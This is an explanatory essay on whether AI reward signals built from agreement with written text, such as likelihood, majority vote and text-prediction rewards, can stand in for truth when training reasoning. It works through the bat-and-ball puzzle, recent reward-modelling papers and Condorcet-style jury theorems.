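# Can agreement with written text stand in for truth when reward models judge reasoning?

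## What it means to reward reasoning for matching what people write

Developers train AI systems to reason partly by having a program score the arguments a model writes, then making high-scoring arguments more likely. For some questions, the score can come from an answer key or a proof checker. For many others, no such check exists, and researchers have proposed scores that depend, directly or indirectly, on how closely an argument resembles what people commonly write. Such a score is useful only to the extent that common reasoning is correct. A small arithmetic puzzle shows how common reasoning can be wrong.

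A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although the first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05, and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the puzzle one of three items in a short test of whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. Nearly everyone answered either 5 cents, which is correct, or 10 cents, so the wrong answers were concentrated on one number. People who got the puzzle right had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, but Frederick never saw 5 cents crossed out and replaced with 10.

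Suppose a judge, meaning a program that scores reasoning, receives two written solutions. In the first, the bat costs a dollar more, so taking a dollar from $1.10 leaves 10 cents for the ball. The second is the algebra above. If the judge's standards come from reasoning that people commonly produce, the subtraction argument benefits from being short, fluent and similar to the arithmetic in many school exercises. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) discusses this same example as a weakness of its own method, which searches through possible reasoning steps and uses a small learned predictor to decide which branches to keep. The predictor may score the subtraction argument highly because it is coherent as language, and the search may then drop the algebraic branch before exploring it. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens.

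Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested how models themselves answer such puzzles, using 150 new variants of Frederick's three items written by assistants. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, the food processor costs $40 more, and the model must give the price of the rice cooker. (The answer is $80; the tempting answer is $160.) A late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer on 86.7% of the variants and the right one on 5.3%. The same model solved every item of the bat-and-ball type once the researchers removed the "more than" phrase, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. GPT-4 got about 98.6% of the full set right. A model fitted to human writing can therefore reproduce a human error very faithfully, and later training can remove it. The puzzle has been easy for leading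 models since 2023, and it now serves as an example small enough to check by hand.

Hagendorff and Fabi avoided the original wording because the models might have memorised it. The bat-and-ball problem is famous, and people mostly write about it to explain the trap, so the corpus (the text on which a language model trains) may well contain more correct solutions than wrong ones. What people commonly write differs from what they commonly think, so the worrying errors are probably those that are not yet well known.

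### Language models, rewards and reward models

A language model is a probability distribution over text, as defined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Training on a corpus adjusts this distribution to approximate the one the corpus came from. Suppose 70 of every 100 solutions in a corpus give the ball's price as 10 cents and 30 give it as 5 cents. A perfectly fitted model will then write "10 cents" about 70% of the time, because fitting does not depend on which answer is true. Kalai and colleagues note that large corpora contain many factual errors, which a model may replicate at this stage, and that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions.

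Much of that later training is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a question. Each response receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely. It adjusts the policy π to raise the average reward r(x, y), where x is the question and y is a response from π. Most designs subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

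Among the possible sources of reward, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic verifiers (exact-answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers) from learned ones. A learned reward model is usually a language model trained further to output a score. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The term "reward model" can also cover a simple rule that outputs a score.

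*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two kinds of reward. An outcome reward gives one number for the whole response, typically for its final answer, while a process reward gives a number at the end of each step. With an answer key, an outcome reward for the bat and ball problem is simple to assign, with 0 for the subtraction argument and 1 for the algebra. A process reward is harder to assign because the opening line of the subtraction argument ("the bat costs a dollar more") is true, and the error lies in the word "so" that follows it. Catching that error requires understanding why the inference fails, and a scorer that has only learned which steps usually follow which will miss it.

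### Three things called consensus

Writers on this subject use "consensus" for at least three different quantities, and the bat and ball separates them.

One is likelihood, the probability that a model of the corpus gives to a text. Pan and colleagues list it among the rewards a model can generate for itself. A response scores higher the more probable it is under the original model. In the 70/30 corpus above, the usual subtraction argument would tend to score higher than the algebra. But likelihood belongs to particular wordings rather than to answers, so the most probable text can be wrong even when most solutions are right. Suppose that in another corpus 60% of solutions are right, spread evenly over six different wordings, while the 40% that are wrong all use the same sentence. Each correct text then has a likelihood of 10%, and the wrong one has 40%.

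Li and colleagues derived a reward of roughly this form, in a proof that Pan and colleagues summarise. The derivation assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. That may be close to true of a collection of refereed proofs, but for the bat-and-ball problem, whether the text is that reliable is the question in dispute.

A reward can also be based on the likelihood of a reference text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) rewards a chain of reasoning for making a given reference answer more probable. The reward therefore depends on what the writer of the reference put down. The algebra should score well if the reference answer is 5 cents, but the subtraction argument should score well if the references were gathered from a forum where people posted their first guess.

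A second quantity is the most frequent answer, among many samples from one model or among the answers of several models. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual version, a majority-vote reward, which samples a group of responses and gives 1 to every response that ends in the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. ("Majority" conventionally means the largest share, not necessarily more than half.) Suppose seven of ten samples say 10 cents and three say 5 cents. A widely used training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward. Under an answer key that marks 5 cents correct, the average is 0.3, so the 5-cent samples get +0.7 and the 10-cent samples get −0.3. Under majority vote the average is 0.7, so the 10-cent samples get +0.3 and the 5-cent samples get −0.7. The algorithm then rescales these numbers without changing their signs. The same ten samples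 therefore push the policy toward 5 cents under the answer key and toward 10 cents under majority vote. Chen and colleagues consider the main risk of the method to be that the model converges on a popular but incorrect answer.

On the more favorable corpus, majority vote picks the correct answer, 5 cents, because it counts the six correct wordings together. Choosing the single most likely text gives the common wrong answer.

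A judge trained on human preferences can also reward text for being familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour responses that language models assign higher likelihood, even when the responses are matched for correctness. A reward model that captured these preferences perfectly would therefore have the same bias, and collecting more preferences of the same sort would not remove it. AI judges show related biases. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes judge models that favour text about commonly known facts over a response that follows the instruction precisely. Work reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) traced AI judges' apparent preference for their own writing to a preference for predictable text, whoever wrote it.

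With the bat and ball, a hurried annotator who has not solved the puzzle could pick the solution that sounds like the one they would have given. The reward would then favor answers that commonly come to mind, even though no one measured how common they are. An annotator who knows the puzzle would choose the algebra, so this effect depends heavily on who does the annotating. The matched-correctness finding concerns only equally correct solutions, so it shows that familiarity adds to the score but not whether familiarity can outweigh a visible mistake.

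### Why anyone wants such a reward

An answer key is preferable to a score for matching what people write, but answer keys are seldom available. Chen and colleagues point to the cost and limited coverage of human-annotated answers. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, call step-by-step human annotation prohibitively expensive and add that even people find it difficult to judge the quality of reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong rewards work well for short mathematical answers and for code, but do not extend naturally to long written proofs or open-ended text. A lot of reasoning that people care about also has no final answer to look up, such as reasoning about whether a historian's explanation fits the evidence or whether a contract clause covers an unforeseen case.

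Formal proof checkers help with part of this. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however unusual the proof is. But it can only check problems written in its own formal language, and Chen and colleagues note that a check may fail because the answer is wrong or merely because the translation or the proof search failed. Outside mathematics and programming, there is usually no formal language to translate the problem into.

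This is why many recent designs try to do without a verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) both aim to extend the success of checked rewards to broader domains, but both still use a reference answer. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that also drop the reference answer and take the reward from the model's own votes, confidence or internal signals. A developer can easily compute such rewards for any question that a model can attempt.

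Rewarding agreement with the majority also has a reasonable basis. Before anyone trained models on majority votes, researchers used them to choose answers. They sampled many lines of reasoning and reported the most common conclusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts that this worked better than taking a single chain of reasoning, so on the questions tested, how often an answer appeared was evidence of whether it was correct.

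### Arguments and conclusions

An answer key makes it easy to penalise a wrong conclusion, but a bad argument for a right conclusion is harder to penalise. Someone might reason that the ball costs 5 cents because the last two digits of $1.10 make ten, and half of ten is five. This rule gives the right price only by luck. If the bat cost only 90 cents more than the ball, the ball would cost 10 cents, but the rule would still give 5. An outcome reward would give this argument full marks even with a perfect answer key.

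Pan and colleagues say the main reason to build process rewards is that models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments on this problem, including a check in which a second model must predict the answer from the question and the chain of reasoning. Majority vote has the same problem as outcome rewards because it also uses only final answers.

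A rare argument can lead to a common conclusion. In a class where everyone gets 5 cents by algebra, one pupil might draw two bars of different length and read off the difference. Majority vote would give that pupil the full reward, but likelihood and familiarity would give less because the method is unusual. Marking such solutions down loses some variety and perhaps a method that would have worked on harder problems. Rare conclusions fare worse. When seven samples in ten give 10 cents as the answer, a majority-vote reward gives the 5-cent samples nothing, however good their reasoning, and the other two kinds of consensus probably disfavour them too.

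### When the common argument is the right one

Whether agreement with written text can stand in for truth depends on which questions the more common argument tends to answer correctly, and on what training does when that argument is wrong.

Whether the most common answer is correct depends less on how many people are right than on how the others go wrong. If 30% of answers are correct and the other 70% are spread evenly over twenty different mistakes, each mistake gets only 3.5%, and the correct answer is easily the most common. If the same 70% share one mistake, that mistake is more than twice as common as the correct answer. The subject matter doesn't reveal which case applies. Frederick compared the bat-and-ball problem with one about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more. The algebra is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), yet people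 missed the bat-and-ball problem far more often because its round numbers made the shortcut tempting.

When the majority is wrong, training differs from a single vote because it repeats. Someone who adopts the most popular answer to a question makes one mistake and can return to the minority view later. A policy trained on a majority-vote reward may start with 5 cents in three samples out of ten and end with it in none, leaving no samples with that answer to reward. Training concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred, which researchers call sharpening. The damage need not be large, because a policy learns from many questions at once, and what it gains on those where the majority is right may carry over to those where the majority is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) goes further and argues that majority-vote rewards track verified rewards even though some of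 the votes are mistaken.

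## How text frequency becomes a reward

The best argument for using the corpus as a judge is mathematical. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that every language model trained to predict text already contains a reward model, which a developer can extract without collecting human ratings. Its score, which they call the endogenous reward, is the logarithm of the response's likelihood, apart from a term that is the same for every response to a question. The proof's justification for using this score depends on an assumption about the people who wrote the corpus.

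### From predicting text to scoring it

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Given the text so far, s, the model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token a. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Writing Q(s, a) for the logit and α for a positive scale factor,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α),

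where the sum runs over all tokens a′. Training raises the average of log π(a | s) over the tokens of the corpus.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a problem that looks quite different. Instead of searching for behaviour that earns a given reward, it takes recordings of an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain them. One method does this by finding a "Q-function", which estimates the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. It picks the Q that maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

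Q(s, a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α).

Dividing this expression by α gives exactly log π(a | s). The two problems are therefore the same, and the logits of a trained language model already solve the inverse one.

The next step is to get from Q to a reward. Q covers the current token and everything that follows it, so the value of what follows has to come off. Let V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) be the value of the text so far, and let s′ be the text after adding token a. The reward for that token alone is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). The formula for π also gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s), and substituting this in gives

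r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Adding up these rewards over a whole response makes the V terms cancel in pairs, since the V(s′) of one token is the V(s) of the next, and V is zero at the end. What remains is

R(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it makes no difference when comparing two responses to the same question.

If a shared error is ten times as probable as the correct argument, it scores α log 10, or about 2.3α, higher. The gap depends only on the ratio, so it is the same for probabilities of 50% and 5% as for 0.1% and 0.01%. Li and colleagues turn scores into preferences with a standard formula, in which the chance of preferring the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). With α = 1, the judge prefers the error 10 times out of 11, which matches the 10-to-1 odds in the corpus.

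Length matters too. Every token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long responses score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token subtraction argument for the bat and ball scores about −4.5α and a 60-token algebraic solution about −13.4α. That gap is far larger than the one for a tenfold difference in popularity, and it has nothing to do with what anyone believes. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but brings another problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on several rewards computed from its own probabilities. The raw probability of a response drove the model toward overly brief answers, and the averaged versions drove it toward repetitive text. (Their rewards changed as the model changed, whereas Li and colleagues keep the scoring model fixed, which is probably more stable.)

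### What the proof assumes about the writers

Nothing in the derivation so far requires the corpus to be good. The same steps, applied to a million copies of the subtraction argument, would produce a reward that the subtraction argument maximises. To connect the reward to quality, Li and colleagues assume that the text comes from an expert whose writing is optimal for the true reward, with some randomness. Under that assumption, they prove that the model's preference between any two responses differs from the true preference by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the largest gap, on any token, between the expert's log-probability and the model's. A model that closely imitates such an expert therefore judges responses well.

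Under the premise, the expert writes responses at random, each with probability proportional to exp(true reward/α). The expert can make mistakes, but a worse response must be rarer than a better one. The premise can therefore hold when writers make many different mistakes, since each mistake can then be rarer than the correct solution. It fails when most writers make the same mistake, because that mistake is then more common than the correct solution.

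So misconceptions violate the premise, though the algebra still holds. A better model doesn't help, because as ε shrinks toward zero, the judge's ranking approaches the writers' own, and on these questions the writers rank the error first.

A second theorem concerns training. A model that imitates text token by token can make a small slip, find itself in a context unlike anything in its training data, and then make larger slips. Li and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall from the expert by a quantity that grows with H². If the developer instead trains the model by reinforcement learning on its endogenous reward, the bound grows only with H. This supports using the reward, but both results are upper bounds, and both measure the distance to an expert whom the theorem assumes to be right. Li and colleagues also point out that repeating the process brings no further gain, because the trained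 policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

### How well it works

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses in which the judge has to pick the better one. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, it picked correctly 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. That is impressive for a method that needs no extra training, but the results varied widely by category. On chat, the endogenous reward scored 84.7% and the best trained model 69.5%. On mathematics it scored 56.7% against 60.6%, and it was also behind on code and safety. On the benchmark's hard pairs it scored 49.4%, which is about chance.

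A developer can also ask the same model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. This did worse on average than scoring by the probability of the response (64.6%), but better on mathematics (58.5%) and much better on the hard pairs (57.8%). The model seems to have contained some information about correctness that the probability of the response did not capture.

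The training results are more favourable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition-style problems, using a frozen copy of the same model to supply the reward. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. It improved on all five, most of all on Minerva (12.1% to 22.8%). In the example they print, the original model lapses into nonsense and Python code partway through its solution, while the trained model gives a short, clear answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from reduced rambling, which the second theorem would predict, rather than from better mathematical judgement.

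Neither test singles out questions whose most probable answer is a shared error. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that a model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are factually wrong. They suggest correcting the model periodically with human feedback or rule-based checks.

A partial defence is that likelihood depends on the prompt, so the same corpus can favour different responses in different contexts. When Li and colleagues described an academic setting in the prompt, the reward favoured the response preferred in that setting 76.9% of the time. With a prompt about entertainment, it favoured that response only 30.4% of the time. A developer could perhaps prompt for text as a careful mathematician would write it, so that arguments are compared with better writing. But the experiment measured the preferences of different professions,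 and it doesn't show that prompting works as well for truth.

### Bland text and changed wording

Even where the common argument is right, a likelihood reward has side effects. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe one, triviality bias, in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. If the reward for a token is its log-probability under a fixed model, and the policy may choose any distribution over tokens, then the average reward is a weighted average of fixed numbers. It is highest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the policy that maximises it always writes the most probable token. In creative writing this produces stock phrases. On a question where the fixed model writes a shared error 70% of the time, that policy writes the error every time.

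The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. If the penalty has weight β and the reward is α times the starting model's log-probability, the best policy is proportional to the original probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = β and one wording for each answer, a 70/30 split between two answers becomes about 84/16.

The correction that Wang and colleagues propose is interesting for reasons beyond style. They compare two versions of a model, a generalist with probabilities π_b and a specialist with probabilities π_s, which is the generalist after further training on high-quality text. The corrected reward for a token is

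log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s/π_b),

where k and λ are positive constants. The added term is positive for tokens that the good text made more probable, and it fades out for tokens that the specialist already considers nearly certain.

Suppose the generalist gives 10 cents a probability of 70% and 5 cents 30%, and further training moves the specialist to 55% and 45%. The wrong answer, 10 cents, still has the higher plain log-probability, at −0.60 against −0.80. With k = λ = 1, the corrected scores are about −0.71 for 10 cents and −0.58 for 5 cents, so the right answer ranks first. The correction can therefore rank a minority answer first if careful writers favour it more than writers in general do. Wang and colleagues did not test it on misconceptions, and it requires someone to choose the careful writers.

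In the paper's experiments, the plain endogenous reward improved a model's performance at mathematics despite triviality bias, at least over runs of the length tested. The starting point was a mathematics model trained on 45,000 worked examples. Training with the plain reward raised its average over six benchmarks from 44.1% to 48.9%, and training with the corrected version raised it to 50.2%.

The other side effect is sensitivity to wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and preference data. An explicit reward model adds a small component that computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. An implicit one scores the response by its probability relative to its probability before training. In one experiment, they trained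 both kinds to favour responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both had perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

That is far worse than guessing, because making "I agree" more probable as the opening of a response can make other ways of agreeing less probable. A paraphrase of the favoured response may therefore score lower. The effect also appeared in mathematics, where explicit models reached an accuracy of 0.988 and implicit models 0.515 on solutions whose surface form differed from the training data. A correct argument in unfamiliar words would presumably score lower for the same reason.

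However, the implicit models did better (0.720 against 0.621) when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, so they are not worse in every setting. The judges in this study also learned from preference pairs, which the endogenous reward does not use, so the findings apply to it only by analogy.

The same paper also answers one objection to likelihood rewards by showing that a judge built on probabilities can recognise a solution it could never write. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, it told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a valid one. An extremely improbable correct solution can still score higher than the wrong ones if they are even less probable, so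 a correct argument is in trouble when a rival error is more common than it is.

### Rewards for predicting real text

Other designs reward a model for predicting what an author wrote. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced one called reinforcement pre-training, or RPT. The model sees the start of a passage, reasons in writing about what comes next, and predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, concentrating on tokens that are hard to guess. The model's accuracy on the hardest of these tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

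Exact matching gives no reward to a prediction that expresses the author's thought in different words. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLPT, in which a model predicts whole sentences and is rewarded when a second model judges that the prediction means the same as the real sentence. The passages came from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

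*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) gives each written thought a graded reward based on how much it raises the log-probability of the real next token, compared with a slightly older copy of the model that predicts without thinking. This training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%.

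These benchmarks have answer keys, so the gains are good evidence that predicting real text teaches reasoning that often reaches the truth. The reward for a shared error follows from the definitions. Suppose a passage states the bat-and-ball problem and stops just before the ball's price, and 70% of authors continue with 10 cents, which is wrong, and 30% with 5 cents, which is correct. Under RPT, predicting 10 cents earns an average reward of 0.7, and predicting 5 cents earns 0.3.

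The graded reward works differently but is no better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that its average measures how much closer a thought brings the model's predictions to the distribution of the data. Suppose the model gives each answer 50% without thinking. A thought that solves the puzzle and raises the probability of 5 cents to 95% gains 0.64 when the writer was right and loses 2.30 when the writer was wrong, for an average of −1.42. The best possible thought leads the model to predict the proportions in which people wrote each answer, 70% for the wrong one and 30% for 5 cents, and earns +0.08. The model does best by predicting what people will say, and solving the puzzle helps only to the extent that they solved it.

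Dong and colleagues give an example of reasoning that fits this description. To predict the next word in a passage about vectors, the model reasons about which phrases commonly follow the preceding words and what usually comes at that point in educational texts.

Real passages usually give more context than this one, though. A model that can distinguish a textbook from a forum post will predict 5 cents in the textbook. If the author then checks the sum, the model needs the right price to predict the check. Prediction therefore rewards a model for learning both the right answer and the common mistake, and for using context to predict which comes next. It remains unclear which of the two the model gives when a user simply asks the question.

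### Rewards that start from an accepted answer

Other designs also use likelihood, but they measure it on a supplied answer. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) let the model reason, then replace its final answer with the reference answer and average the probabilities the model gives to the reference tokens. They subtract the same average computed without any reasoning, so that the model gets no credit for an answer that is easy to guess. An average is steadier than a product. If one token's probability in a three-token answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

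A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, slightly above the 52.6% it averaged when trained with rule-based answer checking. As with other reference-based rewards, the connection to truth comes from the reference, not from how common an argument is in the corpus. The reward probably still favors familiar arguments somewhat, because it measures whether this particular model can follow an argument to its conclusion. A valid but unusual argument that the model cannot follow would receive a low reward.

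These rewards work best on problems with easily checked answers, where they are least needed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer matched right-or-wrong rewards on short mathematical answers. One 3-billion-parameter model solved 43.3% of a standard set of problems, against 42.7%, when it always chose its most probable token. On long written proofs, the same reward shrank the reasoning before the proof from 474 tokens to about 9, and the model ended up no better than one trained to imitate the proofs. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. In these runs, the model learned to reproduce proofs with almost no reasoning first. The researchers offer several possible explanations but do not settle on one.

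A developer can also learn the reward from examples of good work, by training a critic to tell an expert's reasoning from the model's. But the critic may learn the expert's style. To counter this, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the model's own reasoning as good whenever it reaches the expert's final answer, and add expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples. The critic therefore can't rely only on who wrote the text. Training on its scores beat plain imitation in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset. On school arithmetic, one model reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for imitation. The expert's answer still defines what is right, so if the expert says 10 cents when the correct answer is 5 cents, every solution that reaches 5 cents counts as bad.

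In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model against a critic. The critic receives an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns a reward when the critic picks the wrong one. The method beat others that work without a checker by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and by 8.2 on a set of mathematics problems. Cai and colleagues say that expert material is abundant in other fields, and give the example of highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

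That example shows how easily popularity can be mistaken for expertise. Readers upvote answers they approve of, so readers who share a misconception will upvote answers that contain it. Training rewards the critic for identifying the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the "experts" make a characteristic mistake, the critic can learn to treat it as a sign of expertise, and the model can then earn reward by copying it. Cai and colleagues did not train on such answers, so how often this would happen is unknown.

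### Is written text an external source of truth?

He and colleagues divide rewards that need no human labels into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own outputs, and external ones. They put RPT, RLPT and the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues in the external group because, in their view, unlabelled text contains a "latent ground truth" that does not depend on the model's internal state. Dong and colleagues, however, call their own reward intrinsic because it comes directly from the training text.

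He and colleagues have a good argument for basing the reward on published text. When a model's own confidence supplies the reward, the reward can rise simply because the model has become more confident. Training does not change published text, so a policy that has become confident in the answer 10 cents will keep losing reward on a textbook's solution. Text also contains much that a given model has not yet learned, so more text adds new information, which the model's own votes cannot do.

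But they place text in the same group as compilers and proof checkers, which are external in a stronger sense. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if every author in the field has published it. A model trained to predict text is rewarded whenever it reproduces what the author wrote, including mistakes. The text is independent of the model but not of errors that its authors share, and independence from those errors is what matters for this purpose.

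The two groups also differ less than their labels suggest. Over many similar passages, the average RPT reward for a prediction is the share of authors who continued that way. A model fitted perfectly to the same passages assigns the prediction that share as its probability. A reward from real text and a reward from a frozen model's likelihood therefore rank predictions in the same order once the model fits the passages perfectly. Until then, real text has an advantage, which could be considerable for a correct but rare argument. A model may barely have learned a proof that appears in one paper, but predicting that paper still rewards it for reconstructing the proof.

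The evidence does not settle how far this advantage goes. He and colleagues tested an external reward using self-verification, not text prediction, so they argued for their claim about text but did not test it. The gains from RPT and related methods come from text that had usually been selected. Dong and colleagues used solutions to competition problems, which are mostly correct. The RLPT team filtered web pages with rules and then with a language model that assessed their quality, and added a curated set of mathematics questions and answers. Such selection can bring a corpus much closer to the expert that the proof requires. But the filter then does part of the judging, and a filtering model that shares a misconception will probably let it through.

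## What jury theorems require before a majority can be trusted

Filtering a corpus helps only when the filter's mistakes differ from the authors' mistakes. The same condition determines whether a majority of people is more reliable than one person. Mathematicians have studied that question since 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem, a result about how often a majority of fallible voters is right.

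Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability p, called the voter's competence, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Condorcet proved that if p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If p is below one half, that chance falls toward zero.

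When each voter is independently right with probability p above one half, adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes its majority more likely to be right. The newcomers change the result only if the correct side was one vote behind and both are right, or if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. If p = 0.6 and the group starts with one voter, the chance that the first voter is wrong and both newcomers are right is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The chance that the first voter is right and both newcomers are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. Going from one voter to three therefore raises the chance of a correct result from 0.600 to 0.648. Each later pair also corrects a wrong result more often than it overturns a right one, in the same ratio of p to 1 − p, here three to two.

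With competence 0.6, the majority is right with probability about 0.75 for 11 voters and 0.98 for 101. With competence 0.4, the figures are 0.25 and 0.02. In a large enough crowd, the majority is almost certain to be right even if competence is barely above half. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that with 100,000 voters and a competence of 0.51, the majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since real electorates are far from infallible on factual questions.

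### More than two answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even with less than half of them. The majority-vote reward uses this rule. They proved that the correct option is the most likely to win if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong option, and that its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

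The proof pairs every result in which a wrong option wins with a more probable result in which the correct option wins, by swapping the two options' vote totals. Suppose a voter picks the correct option with probability 0.3 and a particular wrong option with probability 0.2. Two votes for the correct option and one for the wrong option have a probability proportional to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018. With the totals swapped, the probability is proportional to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012.

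The table gives the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than any other answer. List and Goodin calculated the figures for 11 and 101 voters, except in the two rows where a single wrong answer is ahead, which follow from the same formula.

| Chance of picking the correct answer | Chances of picking each wrong answer | 11 voters | 101 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 1 |
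| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.247 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.873 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.812 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.078 | under 0.001 | 0 |

Voters in the last two rows are equally competent, but 101 of them usually get the question right when there are four wrong answers to choose from and almost never do when there is one tempting wrong answer. The effect is milder in the middle rows. When 40% of voters are right, a crowd of 101 does noticeably worse if the most common wrong answer attracts 35% of the votes than if it attracts 30%.

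This is encouraging for mistakes such as arithmetic slips, which tend to produce many different wrong numbers. But if one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, adding more text of the same kind won't help.

### What has to stay fixed

Competent voters' answers are correlated simply because they all respond to the truth. If one competent juror thinks a defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is guilty, so a second competent juror probably thinks so too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use this case in *Independent Opinions?* to show that the independence condition has to hold something fixed. The classical condition fixes the correct answer, so given that the defendant is guilty, one juror's opinion should carry no further information about another's.

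One voter's error is usually some evidence that other voters are wrong too. In their 2012 paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists all read the same figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also share a theory, such as the assumption that the prices of certain financial contracts seldom move together. If one economist wrongly predicts growth, it is more likely that the shared evidence or theory is misleading, and so more likely that the others are wrong too.

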